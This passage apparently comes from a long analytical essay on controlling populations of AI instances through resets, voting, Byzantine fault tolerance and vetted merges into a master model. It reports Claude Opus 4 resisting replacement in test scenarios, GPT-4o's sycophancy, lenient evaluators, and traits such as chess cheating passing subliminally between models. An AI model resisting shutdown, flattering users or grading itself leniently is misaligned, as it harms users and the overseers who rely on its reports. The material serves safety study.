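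In Anthropic's coding experiments, agents reliably overrated their own work, and it was much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of itself. Early versions of the evaluator found real problems but then rationalised them and approved the work, and it took several rounds of adjustment to get reasonable grades. In one comparison, the full system of planner, builder and evaluator cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, but only the full system produced a working game. These evaluators were checking software for bugs, which is presumably easier than checking another agent's goals.

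### How often to reset

Suppose each instance has a 1 in 10,000 chance of drifting in any given hour and stays drifted until its next reset. A fresh instance needs 5 hours to learn its job. If the operator resets it every *T* hours, it spends 5/*T* of its time learning. Its chance of drifting between two resets is about *T*/10,000. Instances that drift do so halfway through the period on average, so about *T*/20,000 of all instances are in a drifted state at any moment.

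| Hours between resets | Time spent learning | Instances drifted at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.05% |
| 32 | 16% | 0.16% |
| 100 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 316 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 5% |

With a million instances, the choice between the first and last rows is a choice between about 500 drifted instances and about 50,000. Which is better depends on how much harm they do. If an hour of drift does as much harm as losing *k* hours of work, the total cost per hour is

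5/*T* + *kT*/20,000

This is smallest when *T* = √(100,000/*k*). For *k* = 1, the best interval is about 316 hours. Resetting every 10 hours is best only if *k* = 1,000, meaning that one drifted hour does as much harm as losing 1,000 hours of work. That seems far too pessimistic for an instance that proofreads menus, but perhaps not for one that guards a weapons laboratory. Because of the square root, if drift becomes 100 times as harmful, the operator needs to reset only ten times as often.

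Shulman's snapshots would avoid most of the relearning. One instance spends 5 hours learning the job, and the others start from its saved state. But that instance has a 1 in 2,000 chance of drifting during those 5 hours, and if it does, every instance made from the snapshot starts out drifted. The operator therefore has to test a snapshot about as carefully as a new master.

The constant drift rate is probably the least realistic assumption. The customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues followed got worse suddenly, between rounds 50 and 60. Resetting it every 40 rounds might have prevented the problem, but resetting it every 100 would have been too late. They also found that models that trained themselves on tasks they had generated scored gradually lower on a safety test over 200 training steps. In that case there is no safe initial period, and resetting the weights would remove the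 new skills along with the damage.

### Planned restarts in ordinary software

Engineers studied a similar trade-off long before language models. In *Software rejuvenation*, Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995) gave that name to shutting a program down in an orderly way and immediately restarting it in a clean state, preferably when its workload is low. Programs that run for a long time can "age", for example by reserving memory and failing to release it. *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, by Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi, mentions telephone billing systems that crashed or hung, and the Patriot missile system, whose accumulated errors led to a deadly failure. A planned restart also interrupts service, but it usually costs less than an unexpected crash.

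In the model, a program starts healthy and later enters a degraded state in which it can crash. The operator has to decide how long to leave it in that state before restarting it. Restarting after a set delay is best only if the program becomes more likely to crash the longer it stays degraded. If the risk is constant, the operator should either restart the program as soon as it degrades or leave it running until it crashes.

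The table above still has a best interval under a constant risk because a crash is obvious and drift may not be. If people repair every crash at once, restarting a program that hasn't crashed gains nothing when its risk of crashing in the next hour stays the same however long it has run. A drifted instance keeps working, so a scheduled reset can end drift that nobody has noticed.

Good supervision would therefore allow much longer intervals between resets. Suppose a supervisor checks each instance once a day and always recognises drift. Drift then lasts 12 hours on average, and about 0.12% of instances are drifted at any moment, even if scheduled resets are 1,000 hours apart. To do as well without supervision, the operator would have to reset every instance daily, and each instance would lose 21% of its time to relearning. No existing check always recognises drift, however, so scheduled resets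 remain useful for removing drift that the supervisor misses.

Partial restarts use fewer resources than full ones but don't restore a system to health. *Optimizing System Quality of Service through Rejuvenation for Long-Running Applications* (2018) describes models in which a full restart returns the program to its healthy state and a minimal one returns it only to the degraded state it was already in. Compaction is similar to a minimal restart: it replaces the early part of an agent's context with a summary so that the same agent can continue. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied changes in how AI assistants present themselves and talk during long coding sessions. Across 169 compactions in 57 sessions, the drift score changed by an average of only 0.03, which counted as no real difference under a criterion set in advance. Operators probably can't rely on summaries to remove drift.

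### What a reset loses

After a year in the harbour, the scheduling AI has learned that one pilot's arrival estimates are always an hour late, and how to fit awkward ships together in ways that nobody taught it. A 5-hour briefing may cover the first but not the second. Last week it also promised a captain priority on the next visit in return for waiting, but after a reset it doesn't remember the promise. Unless promises are recorded outside the instance, people will soon stop making deals with it.

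Frequent resets also help attackers, who remember everything they have tried. Suppose a forged message has a 1% chance of fooling a fresh instance. An instance that remembered ten forgeries would probably become suspicious of the sender. If the operator resets the instance after each message, the attacker can make 100 independent attempts, with a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. A message that works once may then work on every other instance in the same state.

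A reset also discards unfinished reasoning. An instance that has ruled out nine explanations for a fault may start again with the first after a reset. A bug in Claude Code caused the same kind of loss by accident when it kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning.

The least obvious loss is of corrections to the master's errors. If the master learned from an old chart that a channel is 12 metres deep, an instance may discover from a near-grounding that silt has reduced the depth to 10, but a reset would restore the old figure. A reset would also restore the master's mistakes about values, so an instance that had come to understand its founders' intentions better than the master did would lose that understanding. An automatic reset removes this improvement because it cannot distinguish it from harmful drift.

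Operators can keep the information that a reset would otherwise discard. *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that it is hard to know which parts of a context an agent will need later, and that irreversible choices about what to keep can cause failures. Anthropic's service therefore stores a complete log of each session outside the agent's context, and the agent can look up parts of it. In a germline design, investigators could use such logs to find out why instances drift, while the next instance could start without reading them.

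### Flaws and notes that survive

A reset can return an instance only to the state saved in the checkpoint. Dohi and colleagues note that a restart clears the conditions a software fault has produced so far but leaves the fault in the software.

The Boeing 787 had a fault of this kind. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2015), found that the aircraft could lose all its alternating-current power after running continuously for 248 days, because a counter in each generator's control unit would overflow. A common type of counter overflows after 248.6 days if it counts in hundredths of a second. The FAA ordered airlines to switch the power off periodically, which reset the counters but did not fix the fault. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced that order with a requirement to install new software.

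If the master tends to abandon its goal whenever it sees a certain kind of argument, every fresh instance will too. Resets limit the length of each lapse, but the next instance to see the argument will lapse again.

Notes cause the opposite problem, because they can carry things into the new instance that aren't in the checkpoint. Operators have a strong reason to allow them, since good notes could cut the 5 hours of relearning to a few minutes. Anthropic's resets depended on handover notes. Its *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a feature that reviews past sessions and carries lessons forward, either automatically or after a person approves them. But notes also preserve bad habits. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* gives the example of an agent that saves a convoluted workaround for a simple task and never looks for a better method. Records can also pass on drift, as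 they did in the handover experiment by Menon and colleagues.

The earlier calculation can include this. Suppose the operator resets every 10 hours, and a drifted instance's notes make its replacement drift with probability *h*. Each case of drift then lasts through 1/(1 − *h*) periods on average, and the population settles at these levels:

| Chance that notes pass on drift (*h*) | Instances drifted at any moment |
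|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% |
| 50% | 0.15% |
| 90% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 9% |

If an instance's notes pass on drift 99% of the time, resetting every 10 hours is worse than resetting every 1,000 hours with no notes. If the notes always pass on drift, every instance eventually drifts, however often the operator resets it. The reset schedule therefore matters less than what instances may pass on across a reset. An operator could allow a list of unfinished tasks and reject advice about how to do them, though the list can also be slanted.

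### Whether resets could wrong an AI

Finnveden and colleagues say that frequently resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems. They say AI systems might also be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake, in which case an institution built on resets might be a moral catastrophe. They leave the question open, noting that AI minds could be so different that resets would not harm them, or that people could design them that way. They discuss the method anyway, partly because unscrupulous actors might use it regardless.

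Shulman's argument relied on emulations that would accept deletion. Some people think that survival is a matter of psychological similarity. On this view, deleting an emulation and starting a copy from the night before may be no worse than waking up after a party with no memory of it. Shulman cites a survey about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third of the philosophers surveyed leaned towards saying that the person survives, and slightly fewer towards saying that the person dies. A reset is a harder case because the new instance continues from the checkpoint, not from the instance it replaces. An emulation might also accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier might accept death.

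Shulman suggested choosing willing people to emulate and then using psychological methods to strengthen their willingness. An operator could similarly train a master to welcome resets, but its instances' approval would then be little evidence of whether resets harm them. More frequent resets aren't clearly better or worse. Each one erases less, but there are more of them, and the instance eventually forgets all its work on any schedule.

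In its November 2025 *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, Anthropic also interviews it and records any preferences it has about future models, without promising to act on them. Its reasons include model welfare, which it calls the most speculative, and safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and turned to misaligned behaviour when it had no other option. Resets might provoke similar resistance, so even an operator who doubts that instances have interests has a practical reason to care how they respond.

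Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, making it the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users can still talk to the model, and that the company gave it a place to publish essays after it asked for a way to share its thoughts. Anthropic remains uncertain about the moral status of its models.

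These commitments protect weights, which a germline design preserves anyway. They don't cover the context and memories of a running instance, which a reset removes. An operator could archive those too. A context of a million tokens takes up about 4 megabytes as text, so a million instances that each filled one every 10 hours would produce about 10 terabytes a day, which is affordable for anyone who can run that many. The operator could then restart an instance if people later concluded that it had been wrong to stop it. But the restarted instance would still have its drift, so the operator would have to keep it away from the working population and from the notes that other instances read.

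## Majority voting among redundant copies

A drifted instance can do a lot of harm before its next reset. The operator can prevent some of this harm by giving several instances the same decision and following the majority. Suppose the harbour's operator asks five instances whether a leaking tanker may enter. If one of them has drifted, the other four can outvote it. Voting protects stored bits and von Neumann's circuits in the same way, but AI minds are much more likely than bits to fail together.

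### What a vote can correct

Suppose each instance independently gets 1% of yes-or-no decisions wrong. A majority vote among five instances is wrong only if at least three of them are wrong. There are ten ways to pick three instances out of five, so the chance is about 10 × 0.01³, or 1 in 100,000.

There might also be a 0.1% chance that a common-cause failure makes every instance wrong at once, perhaps because the master learned from a faulty chart.

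| Copies voting | Error rate, independent errors only | Error rate with the shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.10003% |

The error rate stays at or above one in a thousand, however many copies vote. Going from five copies to five thousand would prevent only about one more error in every 100,000 decisions.

A shared cause can defeat a majority vote without fooling every copy. Under Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. The reverse holds when each is right less than half the time. If a certain kind of forged inspection report fools each copy 60% of the time, a majority vote among five copies is wrong 68% of the time, and among 101 copies about 98%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version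 of this result. Voting still converges on the truth if shared influences never push the voters below an even chance of being right, but adding copies doesn't help where they do.

Milder correlation makes extra votes less valuable. If ρ is the correlation between two voters' errors (0 if they err independently, 1 if they always err together), then *n* voters are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

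independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten, and no number of voters is worth more than that.

Copies of one master make some scattered mistakes, and voting removes these. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), taking the most common of several answers from one model raised its accuracy on a set of maths problems by 17.9 percentage points. The gain shrinks as models improve. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) had a model attempt each of 50 olympiad-level problems eight times and vote. With voting, it solved 39.3 problems on average and 42 in its best run. Yet in 20 attempts the same model would find the right answer at least once for about 45 problems, so a wrong answer probably outvotes the right one on some of them.

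### The Byzantine generals

Something also has to count the votes. If one computer does it, that computer can fail. If every instance counts for itself, a faulty instance can send different votes to different instances. Suppose two of the five vote to let the tanker in, two vote to keep it out, and the fifth, which has drifted, sends "yes" to the first pair and "no" to the second. Each pair counts three votes for its own view, so one pair sends out the tugs while the other closes the harbour.

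Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) gave this difficulty its standard form in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. Generals camped around a city can communicate only by messenger, and some of the generals may be traitors. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one the commander sent.

With three generals and one traitor, this is impossible. Consider two cases:

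- The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. The second lieutenant is the traitor and tells the first that the order was to retreat.
- The commander is the traitor, and orders the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat. The second lieutenant truthfully reports this to the first.

The first lieutenant receives the same two messages in both cases, so the lieutenant can't tell them apart. In the first case the lieutenant has to attack, because the commander is loyal, and therefore has to attack in the second case too. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant has to obey the order to retreat. In the second case, then, one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats.

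A fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander said, then follows the majority of the three versions. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true versions out of three. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants have the same three versions and make the same choice.

Coping with *f* traitors takes at least 3*f* + 1 generals. If nine generals could cope with three traitors, then three generals could each act as three of the nine and cope with one traitor, which is impossible. The number of messages in this procedure also grows quickly, from 9 for one traitor among four generals to 156 for two among seven and 3,609 for three among ten.

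Signed messages make the problem easier because a traitor can no longer misreport what someone else said. In the three-general case, each lieutenant forwards the signed order. If the commander has signed both "attack" and "retreat", both lieutenants see this and fall back on the same default, such as retreating. If nobody can forge signatures, loyal members can agree however many traitors there are. But each traitor still has a vote, so loyal members must outnumber traitors for their shared decision to also be a good one, which takes 2*f* + 1 members when *f* are traitors.

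The theory assumes that a traitor can deceive loyal members but can't turn them into traitors. Language models have no such protection, since a message from another instance goes into the same context as their instructions. Voting instances should therefore probably exchange only signed votes, with no arguments, until all the votes are in.

The theory also assumes that all working members give the same output for the same input. Rounding differences can make two working copies of a model word their answers differently, so the operator has to ask questions with a small, fixed set of possible answers.

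### Restoring members in turn

Keeping the number of faulty members within the one-third limit is hard over many years because they accumulate. Castro and Liskov (2000), in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, addressed this by repairing every member on a schedule, whether or not it seemed faulty. This matters because a compromised member may behave perfectly until the attacker controls enough of the others.

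In their system, a timer regularly interrupts each member and hands control to a small program in read-only memory. The member changes its keys so an attacker who learned the old ones can't impersonate it. It then compares its data with the other members' and replaces anything out of date or corrupt. The members take turns, so no more than *f* are recovering at once and the service keeps running. The system can survive any number of failures over its lifetime, as long as fewer than a third of its members fail within one "window of vulnerability". Castro and Liskov could keep this window to between 2 and 10 minutes under normal conditions. An attacker can lengthen it by flooding the network, but members can time each recovery and raise an alarm if it takes too long.

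For example, suppose a group of four members can tolerate one failure, and each member has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. Without repairs, the chance that at least two have failed by the end of a year is about 36%. If each member is restored once a day, the chance that two are ever faulty at the same time during the year is about 0.2%.

This would be a natural way to schedule resets in a germline design, and it could also make handovers safer. A restored scheduler needs a list of the ships that are waiting. It could accept only entries that at least *f* + 1 members report identically, since at least one of those members must be sound. A single drifted instance could then no longer bias the list.

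Castro and Liskov warn that their technique "is not useful if there is a strong positive correlation" between members' failures. They suggest giving members different administrators, locations, operating systems and versions of the software. Instances of one master all have the same weights, so an attacker who finds a message that fools one of them can send it to all of them within a few minutes.

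### Separately written programs

The Space Shuttle's designers prepared for both independent and shared failures. The shuttle carried five identical computers. During launch and landing, four ran the same flight software and checked one another, which protected the crew if one broke. A bug in that software could have affected all four, so the fifth ran backup software from a different company, and the crew could switch to it by hand.

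Majority voting among separately written programs protects against bugs only if the programs fail on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and every version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran each version on a million more.

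Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on each of two inputs.

One shared mistake concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor grasp of geometry, since the specification was clear. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with others.

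Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with five AI coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115. The most common mistake, made across several tools and all three languages, was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

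Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. This overstates the benefit for a typical program, because one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the single programs would have averaged about 173. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. The other two members of a group could outvote the bad program, but voting apparently couldn't remove a mistake that two of the three members shared.

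Showing that programs fail independently is also very difficult. If two programs each fail on one input in 100,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on one input in 10 billion, so a tester would need tens of billions of inputs to check. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need.

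### Correlated errors in language models

Different companies' language models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. If that trend continues, better models will make fewer errors, but a larger fraction of those errors will be shared.

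Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it. By the formula above, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. All nine gave the same answer to 319 questions, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. Some of these questions are ambiguous, so "wrong" sometimes means only that the models disagreed with most people.

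Kohli repeated the test with two other sets of questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) provides a fourth comparison.

| Test | Models voting | Majority correct | Best single model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, third set | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The last column is a demanding standard, because an operator doesn't know in advance which model will be best. In Kohli's first set, the average model was right only 67.5% of the time, so voting was better than picking a model at random. For 98.4% of the questions in the legal test, at least one model gave the right answer, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

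Models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. With a correlation of 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent voters.

These models all had different weights. Instances of one master have the same weights, so their errors are presumably even more alike. But the tests measured errors of fact and reasoning. Drift in goals could be less correlated if it comes mostly from each instance's own history, or more correlated if the instances all read the same documents.

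### Varied briefings and disagreement

Finnveden and colleagues recommend majority voting only for correcting drift that is "effectively random". To address errors that the copies share, they would brief fresh copies differently and vary the order in which each copy sees the evidence and arguments. If the verdict depends on the order, and the copies agree that it shouldn't, something has gone wrong.

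For example, suppose a flawed argument convinces a copy 80% of the time when the copy reads it first and 20% when the copy reads it last.

| Order in which five copies read the flawed argument | Majority convinced | All five convinced |
|---|---|---|
| All read it first | 94% | 33% |
| Three read it first, two read it last | 65% | 2% |

Varying the order makes the majority vote only slightly more reliable. It helps much more if the institution acts only when all the copies agree and treats any disagreement as a warning. This method fails if the argument is equally convincing wherever it appears, because the copies will then tend to agree on the wrong answer. So while disagreement is good evidence of a problem, agreement is much weaker evidence that there isn't one.

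Giving the copies different instructions had no clear effect in the one direct test here. Nitarach gave the eight copies different problem-solving strategies, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. With three mixtures of strategies, the copies solved 38, 40 and 40 problems, compared with an average of 39.3 when all eight had the same instructions. This is weak evidence, because Nitarach ran each mixture only once and a maths strategy is quite different from a briefing on a contested decision.

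Requiring agreement also causes false alarms. If each of five copies independently errs 1% of the time, they will disagree on about 5% of ordinary decisions. An operator could require unanimity for opening a weapons store and a simple majority for assigning a berth. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) studies the choice of threshold using votes from 28 language models on four tasks. It finds that correlated errors can change which threshold is best, so an operator who assumes errors are independent may pick the wrong one.

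When copies disagree, the operator needs a safe fallback. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that had one. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing flaps, and if their outputs differed too much for too long, the system disconnected and the pilots used backup procedures. On railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red whenever two programs disagreed. A harbour can similarly keep a ship waiting outside.

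Finnveden and colleagues also suggest building weak AIs that recognise the troublesome argument and keep it away from other systems. This could protect the original goal, but it could equally suppress a sound argument that the founders were wrong. Waiting can also be dangerous, because if the tanker is sinking, keeping it outside may be the worst choice.

### Voters from different masters

An operator could reduce shared flaws by training several masters and letting their instances vote together. How much this helps depends on how different the masters are. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured the differences between 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts, since texts with similar patterns compress better together. They then compared the models' mistakes on ten other tests. The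 most different pairs still shared more errors than chance would produce, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs.

If three of five voters come from closely related masters, they can outvote the other two while adding little more information than one voter. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes combining the answers within each family of models into one, then taking a vote among the families. This can do better than counting every model equally when some families are much larger than others and each family is usually right.

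A harder problem is that different masters may have different goals. Knight and Leveson could give every programmer the same specification and check the results against a trusted program. Nobody has an equally exact specification of a master's goals, so two masters could disagree about the election with 11 million copies of one citizen. A third master would break the tie, but the majority might only reflect which lesson training taught more often.

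The operator could make the masters' goals more alike by training them on the same examples, but that would probably make their mistakes more alike too. Finnveden and colleagues worry that separate values held by different parts of an institution may diverge and lead to conflict. They prefer one central interpretation of the goal, with several interpreters who settle their differences before anyone acts on the result.

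An operator could also let instances of other masters block an action but not order one. A master with slightly different goals could then delay actions but couldn't direct the population towards its own ends. If each of three such masters wrongly blocked a different 1% of good decisions, the operator would lose 3% of them. That might be acceptable for rare and irreversible actions, such as replacing the master version, but it would be too much for a harbour that has to move ships every hour.

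## Merging what instances learn into the master version

As long as the master keeps the old depth for the silted harbour channel, every new instance starts with the same mistake. A master that never learns also falls further behind on new laws, kinds of ship and methods of fraud. But if the master learns from its instances, changes they acquired on the job can reach every later instance, which the one-way barrier is meant to prevent.

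Operators can avoid part of the dilemma by teaching the master version from outside sources, such as depth surveys. But much of what a million instances learn exists nowhere else, and it can reach the master only by a route from the instances, called a merge channel.

### Six kinds of channel

The possible channels differ in how much information they carry and how well people can check it. The sizes below are rough guesses for a master version with a trillion weights.

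| Channel | Example | Size | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written fact | The channel is 10 metres deep | 100 bytes | Measure the channel |
| Tested tool | A program that works out which ships fit a berth | 10 kilobytes | Read the code and run it on known cases |
| Curated training examples | 10,000 good berthing plans | 10 megabytes | Read the plans, then test the trained model |
| Adapter | Extra weights trained on scheduling | A few gigabytes | Test a model that uses it |
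| Averaged weight updates | The average change in 1,000 instances | 2 terabytes | Test the resulting model |
| Replacement weights | One instance's retrained weights | 2 terabytes | Test the resulting model |

The operator can, without changing the weights, add facts and tools to the signed package that every new instance loads, and delete them later if they turn out to be wrong. A selection of true facts can still be slanted, but people can at least read it.

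An adapter changes how a model behaves without changing its original weights. The usual kind is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. A block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights contains about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-1 adapter adjusts the whole block by multiplying together two lists of 4,096 numbers, so it needs only 1/2,048 as many numbers. Higher-rank adapters use more lists and can make more complicated changes.

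Nobody can read an adapter or a set of weights as a series of claims, so the only way to check one is to test how a model behaves with it. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a merged model may have unexpected weaknesses even when each component was harmless.

A sensible rule is to merge each lesson through the smallest and most readable channel that can carry it. For example, if an instance working at a port learns a new water depth, that can be added as a fact. If it becomes good at fitting awkward ships together but can't fully explain how, passing on that skill may require training examples.

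### One lesson through a vetted channel

Suppose an instance finds that two short ships can share a berth that the old plans gave to one ship at a time. The lesson could reach the master in these steps:

1. The instance proposes the lesson in a short note, with its evidence. It has no permission to change the master.
2. The operator puts the note in quarantine, where no working instance can read it.
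3. People and programs that don't rely on the instance check the claim, for example in a harbour simulator.
4. The operator trains a candidate, which is a separate copy of the master, on examples of shared berths.
5. Testers give the candidate and the old master the same tasks and compare the results.
6. The operator mints 1% of new instances from the candidate, watches them, and raises the share in stages.
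7. If something goes wrong, the operator withdraws the candidate and returns to the old master, which it has kept.

Quarantine prevents the lesson from spreading through shared notes before anyone has checked it. The checkers should also look at how the method gets its results, since waiting times might have fallen only because the instance turned some small ships away. In the comparison, tasks unrelated to harbours may be the most informative, because a lesson about berths shouldn't affect how the model answers medical questions. If it does, the training has changed something else.

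In a population of a million, 1% is 10,000 instances, so an early withdrawal requires 10,000 resets instead of a million. The operator also has to withdraw any notes those instances wrote for others.

The risk grows with each merge. If the operator merges one lesson a week, and each merge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a harmful change that the checks miss, the chance of at least one such change within ten years is about 41%. An operator could bundle the lessons into one release a year and test it more thoroughly, but harmless lessons may become harmful when combined.

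### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI took several of these steps in April 2025 and still released an update to GPT-4o that flattered its users. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. GPT-4o ran in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to a combination of changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that training uses to make some kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the problem worse.

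A thumbs-up rating carries one bit of information into the master version, far less than a written fact does. But training on very many of these ratings can shift a model's general character, and no single rating would look wrong to a checker.

The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and decided to release the update. It later called this the wrong decision. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

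OpenAI could recover quickly because it had kept the old version and ran the model itself. It also said it would add tests for flattery and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good. The second change matters for a germline design because people may first notice a shift in goals as a vague impression, before anyone can measure it.

### Traits hidden in harmless data

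Reading all the training examples may not reveal what a model will learn from them. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment. Cloud's team instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and trained a "student" on the rest. The student started as the same model without the instruction. After training, it chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Teachers that behaved badly in many situations also passed on that behaviour through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

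A toy model shows how this could work. Suppose a single weight, *w*, determines both the number a model writes, 20*w*, and how much it likes owls, 3*w*. The teacher and the student both start at *w* = 1. Raising the teacher's *w* to 1.1 makes it like owls more, and it now writes 22 instead of 20. When the student learns to write 22, its *w* also rises to 1.1, and its liking for owls rises from 3 to 3.3. A differently built model might learn to write 22 by changing another weight that has nothing to do with owls.

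Real models have billions of weights, but Cloud and colleagues proved a general result of this kind, which Vo, Nguyen and colleagues summarise in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). If student and teacher start from the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data can't move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the loss function used to train the teacher.

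A drifted instance may have the same weights as its master and differ only in its context and notes, just as the owl-loving teacher had the same weights as its student and differed only in its instructions. If the operator trains the master on that instance's work, the drift could pass into the master's weights.

Even an accurate report can pass on a trait of the model that wrote it. Gisler and colleagues had a teacher model with a preference for dolphins paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A second model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a filter removed words associated with the trait. Student models trained on the remaining text chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. When the original sentences insulted dolphins, the increase was still 18 points. The increase was 11 to 13 points for eagles, but small or statistically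 uncertain for three other animals.

More complicated traits can pass between models too. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested several:

| What the teacher had | Student before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at counting letters | 27.3% correct | 59.8% correct |
| A tendency to cheat at chess | Tried to cheat in 10.9% of games | Tried to cheat in 58.3% of games |

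The chess student learned only from numbers. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, and its student did the same for 23.5% of prompts with female names but never for male names. A merge could therefore bring in a habit that appears only under certain conditions. In several experiments, including the chess one, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to many possible tokens, which carry much more information than the text it wrote. An operator can reduce this risk by passing on only the text.

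### How robust the effect is

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that subliminal learning is fragile. In their tests, it appeared with adapters but disappeared when training updated all the weights, and it was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks. It also mostly disappeared when the student's system prompt differed between training and testing.

Later experiments overturned part of this account. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, separately for each rank. Traits then transferred most strongly at the lowest ranks. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that favoured cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student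 that could change all its weights. The effect also grew with more data and with penalties that kept a student's weights close to the original. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found the effect in a small model even when training could change every weight.

Using a small adapter or keeping the candidate close to the old master could make hidden traits pass on more strongly, even though a cautious operator might do either to limit unwanted changes. An adapter's small size is therefore a poor measure of its safety.

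Training the master on another model's output would help more. Tang and colleagues compared pairs of models with 160 million parameters each and counted the runs in which a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student:

| What teacher and student shared | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| They were the same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
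| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for cats, dogs or tigers did not transfer through numbers between two model families. But an unrelated model may have other goals, and it can still pass them on openly in what it writes.

### Finding the examples responsible

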